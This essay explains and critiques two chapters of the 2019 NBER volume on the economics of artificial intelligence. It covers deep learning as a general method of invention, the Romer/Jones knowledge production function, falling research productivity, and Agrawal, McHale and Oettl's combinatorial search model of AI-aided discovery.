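# AI and innovation in the NBER volume The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: the chapters by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern and by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl

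## The 2019 volume and the economics of finding ideas

*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* is a collection of papers by economists on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect growth, work, trade and competition. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto edited it for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, and the University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019. Much of the economic writing on AI at that time was about how far machines would replace workers in producing goods and services. Two chapters are instead about what happens if AI changes how people find new ideas: chapter 4, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), and chapter 5, *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019).

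The book grew out of a conference that the three editors organised in Toronto on 13–14 September 2017. NBER's summary of the meeting, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), includes an early version of chapter 4, a draft finished two days earlier and marked as preliminary and incomplete, but not chapter 5. Both papers came out as NBER working papers in 2018, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's in March and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's in April, so they predate today's large language models. Both focus on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large data sets and make predictions from them.

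### Slow growth amid plentiful ideas

Economists measure the effect of new ideas on an economy mainly through total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If a country has the same workers and machines as last year and produces 1% more, its total factor productivity has risen by 1%. The measure is a residual, so it includes the effects of changes other than invention, such as workers moving to better-run firms.

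This residual has grown more slowly in the United States since 1970 than in the half-century before. According to figures that Agrawal and colleagues take from the economist Robert Gordon, it grew 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, 0.57% between 1970 and 1994, 1.03% during the information technology boom of 1994–2004, and 0.40% between 2004 and 2014. Productivity would double in about 37 years at the 1920–1970 rate, but would take more than 170 years at the 2004–2014 rate.

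The slowdown is puzzling because more ideas and more researchers should mean faster progress. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, so each discovery adds to the combinations that researchers could try next. Technological optimists base their case on this. The number of researchers has also grown exponentially. At the 2017 conference, the economic historian Joel Mokyr saw no technological reason for growth in welfare to slow down, while Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attributed the weak statistics mostly to the time firms need to absorb a new technology.

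Agrawal and colleagues start from this puzzle and ask whether AI could ease it. Cockburn and colleagues approach the same subject through the economics of research tools. They open by arguing that AI's effect on the process of innovation may eventually outweigh its direct effect on production.

### The Romer/Jones function

A knowledge production function is an equation that gives the output of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. The version that serves as the workhorse of growth theory goes back to a 1990 model by Paul Romer, which Charles Jones revised in 1995:

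Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ the number of new ideas per year, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ determines how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Economists call the effect of a positive φ "standing on shoulders". The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort, since two laboratories may make the same discovery and the second adds nothing. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

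Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). Romer in effect set φ to 1, so A drops out of the growth rate and a fixed number of researchers can keep ideas growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Jones let φ fall below 1, so the growth rate falls as A grows unless L rises enough to compensate. The key quantity is research productivity, the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers. In the example below, 100 researchers start with 100 known ideas, there is no duplication (λ = 1), and δ is set so that growth begins at 2% a year.

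| | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per year when A = 100 | 2 | 2 |
| New ideas per year when A = 400 | 8 | 4 |
| Growth rate when A = 400 | 2% | 1% |
| Research productivity since the start | unchanged | halved |
| Researchers needed for 2% growth when A = 400 | 100 | 200 |

With φ at 0.5, the researchers find four ideas a year, up from two at the beginning. Their research productivity has still halved, because four is only 1% of 400, whereas two was 2% of 100. Duplication lowers productivity further. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%, so keeping growth at 2% takes about 252 researchers instead of 200.

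The same algebra gives the steady-state growth rate, the constant rate to which an economy settles in the long run. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows with the population at rate n, ideas must therefore grow at λn/(1−φ). With φ at 0.5 and no duplication (λ = 1), a population growing at 1% a year supports 2% growth in ideas; with λ at 0.75, it supports 1.5%. If the population stops growing, exponential growth in ideas eventually stops too. A government subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers raises the growth rate permanently in Romer's version, but only temporarily in Jones's.

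### How far research productivity has fallen

To judge which version fits the facts, chapter 5 relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper tests the hypothesis that research productivity is constant. For the US economy as a whole, it measures the output of ideas by total factor productivity growth, and the input by spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of college-educated men. This gives an "effective number of researchers", the number that the money could have hired. Since the 1930s that number has risen 23-fold, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Most of the fall comes from the growing input. The slowdown in growth contributes less than a factor of two, so the result would hold even if Gordon's recent figures proved too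 pessimistic.

Defenders of constant research productivity argued that aggregate figures like these could be misleading if an economy keeps adding new products. The research workforce can then grow while the number of researchers per product stays level and each product keeps improving at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual products. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth, roughly 35% a year, held fairly steady from 1971. To measure the research effort behind it, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and again divided by a wage. Effort had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since the growth rate had barely changed, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

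The factor depends on whose spending counts. Research productivity for chips fell by a factor of 8 if each firm's research is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and by a factor of 26 on a broader count. The bigger risk is missing data from the early years, which would make the rise in research effort look steeper than it was. Bloom and colleagues guarded against this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild; Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the 1971 total. They found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at similar rates for research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It was also falling in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom et al. 2020), the factor for chips was still more than 18.

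In their baseline they set λ to 1, which ignores duplication. They defend this mainly by arguing that wages already correct for part of the problem. Firms that hire less able researchers as they expand pay them less, so measured effort rises by less. A lower λ would shrink the decline but not eliminate it, and in an appendix they check their main results with λ at 0.75.

A more basic doubt concerns the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. The question is fair because research productivity can halve while the yearly count of ideas doubles, as the table above shows. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be the more accurate title. The benchmark is still reasonable,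 because people experience growth in living standards as percentages and most growth models assume that a constant research effort can deliver constant percentage growth. The evidence supports the claim that each further percentage point takes far more research than it used to, but it does not settle whether a typical scientist now discovers less in a year.

### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

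One explanation for the rising cost, called fishing out, is that people take the easier ideas first and those that remain are harder to find. Agrawal and colleagues associate this view with Gordon and with Tyler Cowen, another economist who wrote about the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so steeply in semiconductors because chips are useful almost everywhere and therefore attracted so much research.

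Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed another explanation in 2009, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge expands, a researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier and can master a smaller share of the whole. Signs of this are that people finish doctorates later, inventors are older when they first patent, and research teams have grown, since specialists must pool their knowledge. The number of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8–9% a year, so it doubles every eight or nine years. Distance and a lack of contacts add to the difficulty, because researchers pick up knowledge more readily from people who work nearby or whom they have met.

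Fishing out concerns the ideas left to discover, while the burden of knowledge concerns the researchers, so the two problems need different remedies. A tool that helps a chemist find relevant papers lightens the burden of knowledge but leaves the remaining ideas just as hard to find. A tool that predicts which untested molecule will work addresses fishing out by helping to find those ideas. In the Romer/Jones function, both problems can appear as a low φ, so the function can't be used to work out what either kind of tool would do.

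### Motors, corn and lenses

Chapter 4 approaches AI through two older ideas about technology. The first is the general purpose technology, which spreads across many sectors, improves rapidly, and prompts further innovation where people use it. This usual definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. The electric motor is a standard example. Cockburn and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David, who traced how the motor changed both the machinery and the organisation of work in manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building.

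The third criterion creates a feedback loop. A better motor makes it worth redesigning the machines that contain motors, and sales of those machines make it worth improving the motor again. Each firm's improvements benefit the others in ways it cannot charge for, so all of them may invest too little, and weak incentives in one industry can hold back innovation in the rest.

The second idea comes from *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches's study of how hybrid corn spread in the United States. As Griliches describes it, breeders pollinate corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, discarding the poor ones, until they have pure inbred lines. These lines are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some of the offspring outdo the original varieties. For years the seed was too expensive to sell because it had to grow on a weak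 inbred parent. In 1918 Donald F. Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two hybrids, the "double cross", which made commercial seed practical.

No single hybrid suited every climate and soil, however. Hybrid corn, Griliches wrote, "was an invention of a method of inventing", a way to breed superior corn for one locality after another. Later economists call this the invention of a method of invention. In his data, five producers entered hybrids in one district of Iowa's official yield test in 1935, and fifty did in 1941. Over roughly the same years, the hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6% to 90%. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but parts of Alabama did not plant even a tenth of their corn acreage with them until after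 1948, twelve years behind parts of Iowa. Someone had to do the breeding again for each region, and seed companies began where they expected the largest profits. A method of invention makes further inventions possible, but people must still choose which ones to attempt and carry them out.

Cockburn and colleagues use lenses to separate a technology's direct usefulness from its value for discovery. Spectacles improve the wearer's sight, and the benefit more or less ends there, while microscopes let scientists see things nobody had seen before and so open new fields of research. (The chapter dates lenses to the seventeenth century, which is right for microscopes and telescopes, but spectacles are some three centuries older.) Breadth of use is a separate matter. The electric motor spread through the whole economy, but chiefly as a way of doing work. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered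 for research, changed how scientists study disease but has no obvious bearing on energy or aerospace, so it is an invention of a method of invention with a narrow range. Digital computing had both the range and the power to change research, and Cockburn and colleagues write that economists still understand the dynamics of such technologies poorly.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argue that deep learning may be another general purpose method of invention, and they support this with counts of papers and patents. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl present a growth model in which AI helps researchers search the possible combinations of existing ideas, and they use it to derive how better search would affect growth.

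## Cockburn, Henderson and Stern: deep learning as a general method of invention

Cockburn and colleagues begin by splitting AI into three branches, because they think only one of them could change research across many fields. Symbolic systems, the most successful approach in AI's early decades, follow hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. Examples include early chess programs and the expert systems that guided medical diagnosis. Robotics covers machines that act on the physical world, from the caged robots of car factories to vehicles that sense their surroundings and react. Learning covers programs that improve from examples. The main case is the neural network, which uses numerical weights to turn inputs into outputs. Training measures how far the outputs are from the right answers and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. Neural networks went in and out of fashion for decades.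 From about 2006 new methods made it practical to train networks with many layers, and in 2012 one such network did surprisingly well in ImageNet, an image-recognition competition.

They then sort examples by two questions: whether the technology is general purpose, and whether it is the invention of a method of invention.

| | Not general purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
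| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those that process brain scans | Deep learning |

Brain-scan algorithms gave neuroscientists a new way to study the brain but have little use outside that field. Autonomous vehicles could spread through the whole economy, but mainly as a way of moving people and goods. Their entry in the table is a forecast, since Cockburn and colleagues write elsewhere in the chapter that robotics is "probably" not general purpose yet. They left symbolic systems out of the table because they thought work on them had stalled. Only deep learning is both a new research method and widely useful, because almost every science has problems of prediction and classification.

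### Why a research tool could matter more than automation

A cheaper welding robot lowers the cost of making cars, but the gains stop growing once every factory has one. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing electric light, then returned to its earlier trend. A research tool can go on producing gains because it affects the supply of new ideas. Much research is a search in which every trial takes skilled labour. If a program can predict which of a million molecules are worth making, each trial costs less, and some problems that were too expensive to study become affordable. Cockburn and colleagues expect that the resulting growth could outweigh any near-term effect of AI on jobs.

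How long the extra growth would last depends on φ in the Romer/Jones function. A better research tool raises the scale constant δ. Like a permanent rise in the number of researchers, this lifts growth permanently if φ is 1, but only temporarily if φ is lower. With φ at 0.5, doubling δ once would lift growth from 2% to 4% at first, but growth would then fall back to 2%, leaving the stock of ideas four times as large as it would otherwise have been. In that case, growth stays higher only if the tool keeps improving. Rapid improvement is one of the criteria for a general purpose technology, so deep learning's place in that column bears on how long the extra growth would last, as well as on how widely deep learning is used.

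### Counting papers and patents

To test the classification against data, Cockburn and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for AI keywords. They sorted 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 into learning (61%), robotics (22%) and symbolic systems (12%), and classed the rest as general AI. They counted papers in computer science journals as work on AI itself and all other papers as applications. They also collected 13,615 US patents granted between 1990 and 2014, using the patent office's classes for AI and robots and searching titles for the same keywords.

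After 2009, the number of applied learning papers more than doubled within seven years, reaching just under half of all AI publications, while the number of AI papers in computer science journals grew little if at all. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of AI papers were appearing outside computer science. Most of the early rise came from researchers outside the United States. The table gives the number of papers in 2004–2006 and in 2013–2015 for some of the fields Cockburn, Henderson and Stern counted.

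| Field | Learning | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 231 → 516 | 69 → 83 | 96 → 84 |
| Neurology | 271 → 970 | 31 → 139 | 35 → 73 |
| Materials science | 209 → 429 | 36 → 225 | 32 → 101 |
| Physics | 343 → 388 | 52 → 122 | 68 → 125 |
| Mathematics | 417 → 414 | 45 → 80 | 54 → 60 |
| Computer science | 3,889 → 4,582 | 1,431 → 1,322 | 827 → 1,125 |

The figures for medicine and neurology fit a technology that is spreading, but the rest of the table is less clear. In six of the eleven fields outside computer science, robotics papers grew faster than learning papers in percentage terms, though from a much smaller base. The table also doesn't compare the counts with the total number of papers. If all of science was growing by the 8–9% a year mentioned earlier, that total at least doubled over the nine years between the two periods. By that rough measure, learning papers'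 share rose strongly in neurology and slightly in medicine, and fell in physics and mathematics.

The patents give weaker support. Robotics had the most, with 5,524, compared with 3,930 for symbolic systems and 3,832 for learning. Learning patents increased in the last few years of the data, and patents take time to examine, so the shift may have appeared later. But 77% of all the AI patents were in computing and only 2% in medicine, so they provide little evidence of use across the economy.

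### What the keywords picked up

The results depend heavily on which keyword belongs to which branch. Cockburn and colleagues filed computer vision under robotics and natural language processing under symbolic systems, but deep learning became the dominant method in both fields during the 2010s. ImageNet, which the chapter uses to showcase deep learning, is a computer vision contest. A paper about a neural network that reads X-rays would count as robotics if "computer vision" was its only keyword. They dropped papers with keywords from two branches, some 2,300 in all. Both practices make the learning branch look smaller than it was. The effect was probably greater towards 2015, when deep learning was advancing fastest in those fields, so the real shift towards learning was probably larger than the reported one.

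Other keywords have the opposite effect. The learning list includes "knowledge representation and reasoning", a central subject of symbolic AI, and "logic theorist", the name of a symbolic program from the 1950s. It also includes "decision-making", which doctors and economists often use without meaning AI. Even "neural network" is ambiguous, because neuroscientists use it for networks of living cells. When Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, removed neuroscience from a sample of health research as a check, the number of neural-network papers almost halved. So the steepest rise in the learning column, in neurology, is also the least trustworthy. And because the list covers all kinds of machine learning, the counts cannot isolate deep learning, the subject of the claim.

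Even with better keywords, the spread of papers across fields can help show whether learning is general purpose, but not whether a chemist who uses a neural network discovers more than one who doesn't. Some of the applied papers may not concern research tools at all. A program that helps a hospital read scans, for example, improves medical care but may not help anyone invent anything. Cockburn and colleagues call their work preliminary, claim support for "at least one" of their hypotheses, and say it is too early to look for the knock-on innovation that a general purpose technology should cause. The idea that deep learning is a method of invention rests on their reasoning and on examples such as Atomwise, a start-up that uses neural networks to look for drugs.

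### How the classification has aged

In 2017, deep learning could reasonably be described as a collection of narrow tools. Cockburn and colleagues cited recognising faces, playing Go and picking up a particular object as examples, and judged recent advances to be far from imitating human intelligence in general. Generative AI has since made that judgement out of date. It produces new text, images or other material from patterns in its training data, and can write computer code, propose chemical structures and prove theorems. A single language model can now do many such tasks, so individual systems also have the generality that Cockburn and colleagues attributed to a family of methods.

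Their low expectations of symbolic systems have held up better. As Baily and colleagues explain, today's language models are neural networks with no predetermined logical structure, unlike earlier systems such as IBM's Watson. Symbolic programs still have a supporting role, such as checking proofs that AI has written. But the breakthrough came in natural language processing, which Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's keyword list had placed under symbolic systems, the stalled branch.

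In 2022, Bianchini and colleagues tested the classification with better data and a narrower definition of their target. They trained a language-processing model on 197,439 abstracts to find phrases associated with "neural network", then used the 30 most frequent suitable ones to retrieve 260,459 documents published between 1990 and 2018. The results confirmed that the method had spread beyond computer science. At the start of the period, about 70% of neural-network papers in the life sciences also counted as computer science. By 2018 only about 20% did, which suggests that biologists and doctors had adopted the method themselves. Neural-network papers were still a small share of research in 2018, at about 1% in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences, though the life-sciences share had grown by 47% in a year.

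Bianchini and colleagues also compared 4,560 health-science papers from 2001–2015 that used neural networks with some 350,000 that did not. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper in the sample had cited together and that later papers cited together again. When they looked only at pairs within the health sciences, neural-network papers scored 18.6% lower on novelty. These papers received about 10% more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. They concluded that researchers were mostly using the method to study familiar topics in more depth, and they preferred to call it an "emerging general method of invention". The novelty result is fragile, because the gap almost disappeared in two of four comparisons when they matched each neural-network paper with a similar one from the same journal and year. The extra citations could partly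 reflect a fashion for neural networks.

A sequel with data up to 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable. It examined about 3 million papers in 80 fields and found that AI papers were, on the whole, both more novel and more often cited. AI papers did worse in a few fields, and the benefits were greatest where knowledge is fragmented, as in the search for drug targets. Unlike the earlier study, the sequel measured novelty mainly by new words, phrases and combinations of them in titles and abstracts. A paper that introduces a named algorithm easily counts as novel by this measure, so the difference between the two results does not show that AI became a more creative tool between 2015 and 2022.

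Baily and colleagues asked the same two questions about generative AI and answered yes to both. They found that its case for being a general purpose technology was strongest on rapid improvement and weakest on adoption. In surveys from around 2024, about 7% of firms in a representative US sample used any kind of AI, compared with 72% in a sample made up largely of big corporations. Adoption has grown since, so that weakness matters less now.

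Baily and colleagues base their case that generative AI is a method of invention on three indicators. People in scientific occupations accounted for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude, seven times their share of US employment. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they presented their earnings. The number of AI-related patents also rose by half. The patent figure is the least convincing, because the rise began in 2018 and levelled off from 2019, years before ChatGPT, so much of it probably reflects older methods. Only 0.9% of all requests to Claude concerned scientific discovery itself. All three indicators measure interest and use, as the counts of papers did in 2017, and Baily and colleagues acknowledge that credible evidence on research efficiency was still needed.

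### Fewer researchers and less understanding

If deep learning does lower the cost of search, laboratories have a reason to spend less on skilled researchers and more on software, computers and data. Cockburn and colleagues thought this might make it easier for newcomers, who can rent software, to enter fields where the data are free, and harder to enter fields where they are not. In 2017 there was hardly any market for trained research tools, but now anyone can use a capable model through a web page or a subscription.

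Cockburn, Henderson and Stern saw a danger to scientific careers. People train for many years because they expect their expertise to be rewarded later. If software does much of the skilled work, fewer people may think the training worthwhile, and a field could run short of the experts who make breakthroughs. They warned that this could "break science" in some fields. But software could also draw people in by shortening training, which the burden of knowledge has been lengthening for decades. In 2022 Bianchini and colleagues doubted that software was yet replacing researchers. The Claude data that Baily and colleagues analysed suggest that this varies by occupation. Programmers handed over the whole task in nearly half of their requests, while economists did so in about 23%.

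Another worry is that a neural network can predict a phenomenon accurately without identifying any of its causes, whereas scientists usually try to explain a phenomenon by a small number of causes. Cockburn and colleagues imagine a deep learning system that works out the double helix of DNA from X-ray images, quickly and at little cost. It would probably still take a person with a broad knowledge of biology to make the more important discovery that each strand can serve as a template for the other. This allows the molecule to be copied, which explains how living things pass on their traits.

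The example assumes a system trained only on X-ray images. A language model has also learned a great deal of biology from its training text and could well suggest the link to heredity. There is dispute over whether it would understand the link. Baily and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the board game Othello without giving it the rules. The model played appropriately even in a setting absent from its training data, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that it had formed an internal model of the game. Critics replied that it was relying on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. If the critics are right, such systems may predict well and still fail to find general laws. Bianchini and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern, warning that science might end up "producing more, but understanding less".

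### The race for data

In 2017 the main deep learning algorithms were public, but the data often belonged to whichever firm had collected them. A firm that enters a market early learns from its users' data, makes better predictions, attracts more users and so collects more data. Cockburn and colleagues therefore expected firms in each industry to race for data, duplicating one another's work, until the winners could shut out their rivals. Research would suffer too, because nobody could learn from all the data at once. Cockburn and colleagues noted that probably more than twenty firms were then doing serious research on autonomous vehicles, and took this as a sign that each hoped for market power later. They recommended policies that encourage competition, openness and data sharing.

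Language models fit this account only in part. Developers trained the early ones largely on public text, and private data did not keep newcomers out. Baily and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that joined the leading developers in January 2025 after a training run that it said cost about $6 million, excluding earlier research. The account may fit better as good public text runs short. Developers are already turning to private data and sensor readings, which are much easier to keep from competitors, although they can also train models on text written by other models.

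Mitchell (2019) points out in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"* that sharing has its own drawbacks. Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, first asks whether AI is a technology for innovation or for imitation. Machine learning identifies what has worked and exploits it, which is a sophisticated kind of mimicry. A news aggregator that uses it to pick stories for each reader provides a new service, but it uses other people's articles, and some publishers called this copyright infringement. The answer matters for policy because inventors often need less protection if AI makes inventing cheaper, since they have smaller costs to recover, but they need more if it makes copying cheaper.

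Mitchell compares AI to a hammer that both needs nails and makes them, because AI uses data and also generates it. Google's search engine attracted users because it was better than the others, and their searches then gave Google data with which to improve it. Property rights in data can encourage the firm that holds the data to invent with AI, but can block invention by other firms, which are left with less data. Forcing firms to share data may also violate the privacy of the people it describes. Since privacy rules will tend to limit sharing, Mitchell wants regulators to watch for weak competition, especially in new areas of technology with few firms.

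Mitchell's objection is stronger for some data than for others. A search engine collects records of searches as part of a business that already pays for itself, so having to share them would probably not stop anyone from running one. But a drug company that has to pay for thousands of laboratory tests to train a model might never run them if it had to give the results to its competitors.

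## Agrawal, McHale and Oettl: a model of AI-aided search for new combinations

Cockburn and colleagues describe how deep learning could make research cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues model a similar idea mathematically to work out how better search would affect economic growth. They call AI a general purpose meta-technology, meaning a general purpose technology for discovering new knowledge. Their model changes the Romer/Jones function, in which new ideas come directly from the stock of existing ones, by having researchers search the possible combinations of existing ideas. Most combinations are worthless, and people have already found many of the good ones, which is why the chapter's title refers to needles in haystacks.

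### From ideas to combinations

The stock of ideas is again A. One researcher can reach only A^φ of them, including both the ideas the researcher already knows and those he or she could look up. The knowledge access parameter, φ, lies between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, a researcher reaches 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. The share within reach therefore falls from 10% to 1% as knowledge grows, which is how the model represents the burden of knowledge.

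Each idea within reach can be either in a combination or out of it, so 10 ideas allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. (Eleven of these contain one idea or none, but that matters little when the numbers are large.) In general there are 2^(A^φ) combinations, and every further idea within reach doubles the number. Discoveries rise far more slowly:

new ideas per researcher = β × [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1]/θ

The discovery parameter β sets the scale, as δ does in the Romer/Jones function. The complexity parameter θ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly discoveries rise with the number of combinations. When that number is large, 1% more combinations lead to about θ% more discoveries. At θ = 0 the fraction would be zero divided by zero, but as θ approaches zero, the formula approaches β × ln(2) × A^φ, where ln(2) is about 0.69. Multiplying this by L^λ, the number of researchers after allowing for duplicated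 effort, gives the Romer/Jones function, which is therefore the case in which discoveries rise least with the number of combinations.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. If a researcher starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time, the number of possible changes is proportional to the number of ideas within reach, as it is when θ is zero. When θ is positive, the researcher can also search further away. Such distant searches are hard when the effect of each element depends on many others, as in a drug molecule, and they expect deep learning to help most in these cases.

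The table gives the output of one researcher when A is 100 and β is 1.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas within reach | 10 | 15.8 |
| Possible combinations | 1,024 | about 59,000 |
| Output at θ = 0 | 6.9 | 11 |
| Output at θ = 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Output at θ = 0.2 | 15 | 40 |

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases output by 58% when θ is zero, but doubles it when θ is 0.1. Better access to knowledge therefore raises output more when researchers also have good search tools.

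The function separates the burden of knowledge, which lowers φ, from fishing out, which lowers θ. It doesn't separate them completely, because Agrawal and colleagues let θ depend both on what nature allows and on how well people can search. A low θ could mean that few good combinations remain, or that many remain but the tools for finding them are poor.

### Three ways for AI to help

AI can help researchers find existing knowledge, which raises φ. The chapter's examples are Meta, a search tool for scientific papers (not the owner of Facebook), and BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for reports on which antibodies work in experiments. The steady-state growth rate is still λn/(1 − φ), so a higher φ raises growth permanently. With the population growing at 1% a year and no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase growth from 2% to 2.5%.

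AI can also raise the discovery parameter β. Because β does not appear in the steady-state formula, this speeds up growth only temporarily, as a rise in δ does, but the economy keeps the extra ideas.

Finally, AI can raise θ by predicting which combinations will work. Agrawal and colleagues give two examples: Atomwise, the drug-discovery start-up that Cockburn and colleagues also cite, and Deep Genomics, which predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell. They assume that θ falls back towards zero as A grows, because the number of combinations grows so fast that eventually no tool can keep up. The steady state then stays the same, and growth is higher only during the return to it.

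The benefit from θ is weaker than the benefit from β, although the chapter does not mention this. Once θ has faded, the stock of ideas is too large for the existing number of researchers to keep it growing at the old rate. Growth then drops below its steady-state rate for a while, and the stock drifts back towards the path it would have followed without AI, so people get ideas sooner but have hardly more of them in the very long run.

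Oddly, this means that a better search engine for papers raises growth permanently, while a tool that predicts which combinations will be useful does not. This is because the model assumes that θ declines as knowledge grows, but that φ stays at its new level once the search engine has improved it. Agrawal and colleagues justify the first assumption by the growing number of combinations, but they give no argument for the second.

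### If θ stays above zero

The outcome is very different if search tools remain as powerful. The next table assumes a constant number of researchers and φ = 0.5, with β set so that growth starts at 2% a year in both cases.

| Ideas (A) | Growth if θ = 0 | Growth if θ = 0.1 | Years to reach A if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 400 | 1% | 1.5% | 82 |
| 530 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 101 |
| 2,500 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 192 |
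| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 220 |

With θ at 0.1, growth falls until there are about 530 ideas and then rises without limit. In this example, the stock of ideas would become infinite after about 221 years. Any fixed θ above zero eventually has the same effect, but a smaller one delays it. Halving θ to 0.05 moves the turning point to about 2,100 ideas.

Research productivity falls for the first century in this example, and Bloom and colleagues also measured a decline in the United States. Their finding therefore does not rule out a later acceleration, but it is not evidence for one, since research productivity also falls when θ is zero.

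Agrawal and colleagues connect this possibility with the "economic singularity". In a 2015 paper, the economist William Nordhaus used this term for the idea that advances in computing and AI could pass a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply. Progress in computing is very fast, but computing is a small part of the economy. It could speed up growth everywhere only if its products replaced other goods or the other inputs that firms use. Nordhaus looked at how easily such replacement happens and concluded that a singularity was highly unlikely.

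The route that Agrawal and colleagues propose does not require computing to replace other products. AI would change how people make discoveries in many fields at once, including medicine and materials, so progress would speed up outside computing too. This avoids Nordhaus's objection, but it requires θ to stay above zero. Their main model excludes that case, partly because endlessly rising growth would break "any reasonable growth model". That is a good reason to leave the case out of a model, but it does not show that the case is impossible.

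A better reason to doubt that more possible combinations will bring explosive growth is that very good ones may be extremely rare. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) describe a 2021 model by Charles Jones in which researchers draw ideas at random and use the best one they find. If outstanding ideas are rare enough, growth can stay at a steady exponential rate even when the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations.

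### Researchers in teams

Researchers can also reach more ideas by working together. Suppose two people can each reach 10 ideas, with no overlap. At θ = 0.1, each discovers 10 things alone, or 20 between them, but as a team they can combine 20 ideas and discover 30 things. At θ = 0, they discover about 14 either way, because output is then proportional to the number of ideas they can reach. Making teams easier to form therefore helps only if θ is above zero.

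The chapter's full model adds η, the probability that an entrepreneur who wants to assemble a team knows any given researcher. Email and file sharing could raise η. With 50 researchers, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the average team from about 4.5 people to 8.3. The model also allows for team members who know the same things and for separate teams that make the same discovery. Either possibility can make η matter even when θ is zero, because larger teams waste effort if their members' knowledge overlaps but save effort if separate teams would have duplicated one another's work.

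In this extension, the number of teams depends only on η, which is hard to believe. At η = 0.1 there are always 11 teams, whether the economy has 50 researchers or 5 million. With 5 million, the average team would have about 450,000 members. When θ is positive, output rises exponentially with team size, so the extension is a poor guide to what a larger research workforce would achieve.

### How much depends on θ

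Agrawal and colleagues predict that growth returns to its old rate, which requires a stronger assumption than they make. They assume only that θ approaches zero as knowledge grows. But output depends on θ multiplied by A^φ, and that product can rise while θ falls. Suppose A grows from 100 to 10,000 while θ halves from 0.1 to 0.05. A researcher then produces 620 ideas, compared with 69 under the Romer/Jones function. For growth to return to its old rate, θ must fall at least as fast as A^φ, the number of ideas within reach, rises.

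This gap matters because computers also improve. Suppose they raise the number of combinations each researcher can usefully search by 3% a year, and discoveries rise in proportion. The total number of combinations grows so much faster that θ still approaches zero. Yet growth in the stock of ideas would settle at 3% a year even with a constant number of researchers. This outcome lies between the chapter's two cases: AI raises growth permanently without causing a singularity.

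A realistic value for θ is also unclear, because it depends on what counts as one idea. Counting each idea as ten would change only the constant in the Romer/Jones function, but in this model it changes an exponent. With 1,000 ideas within reach and β at 1, a θ of 0.1 would give a single researcher about 10^31 discoveries. So either θ is tiny in practice, or each "idea" must be a very large unit of knowledge.

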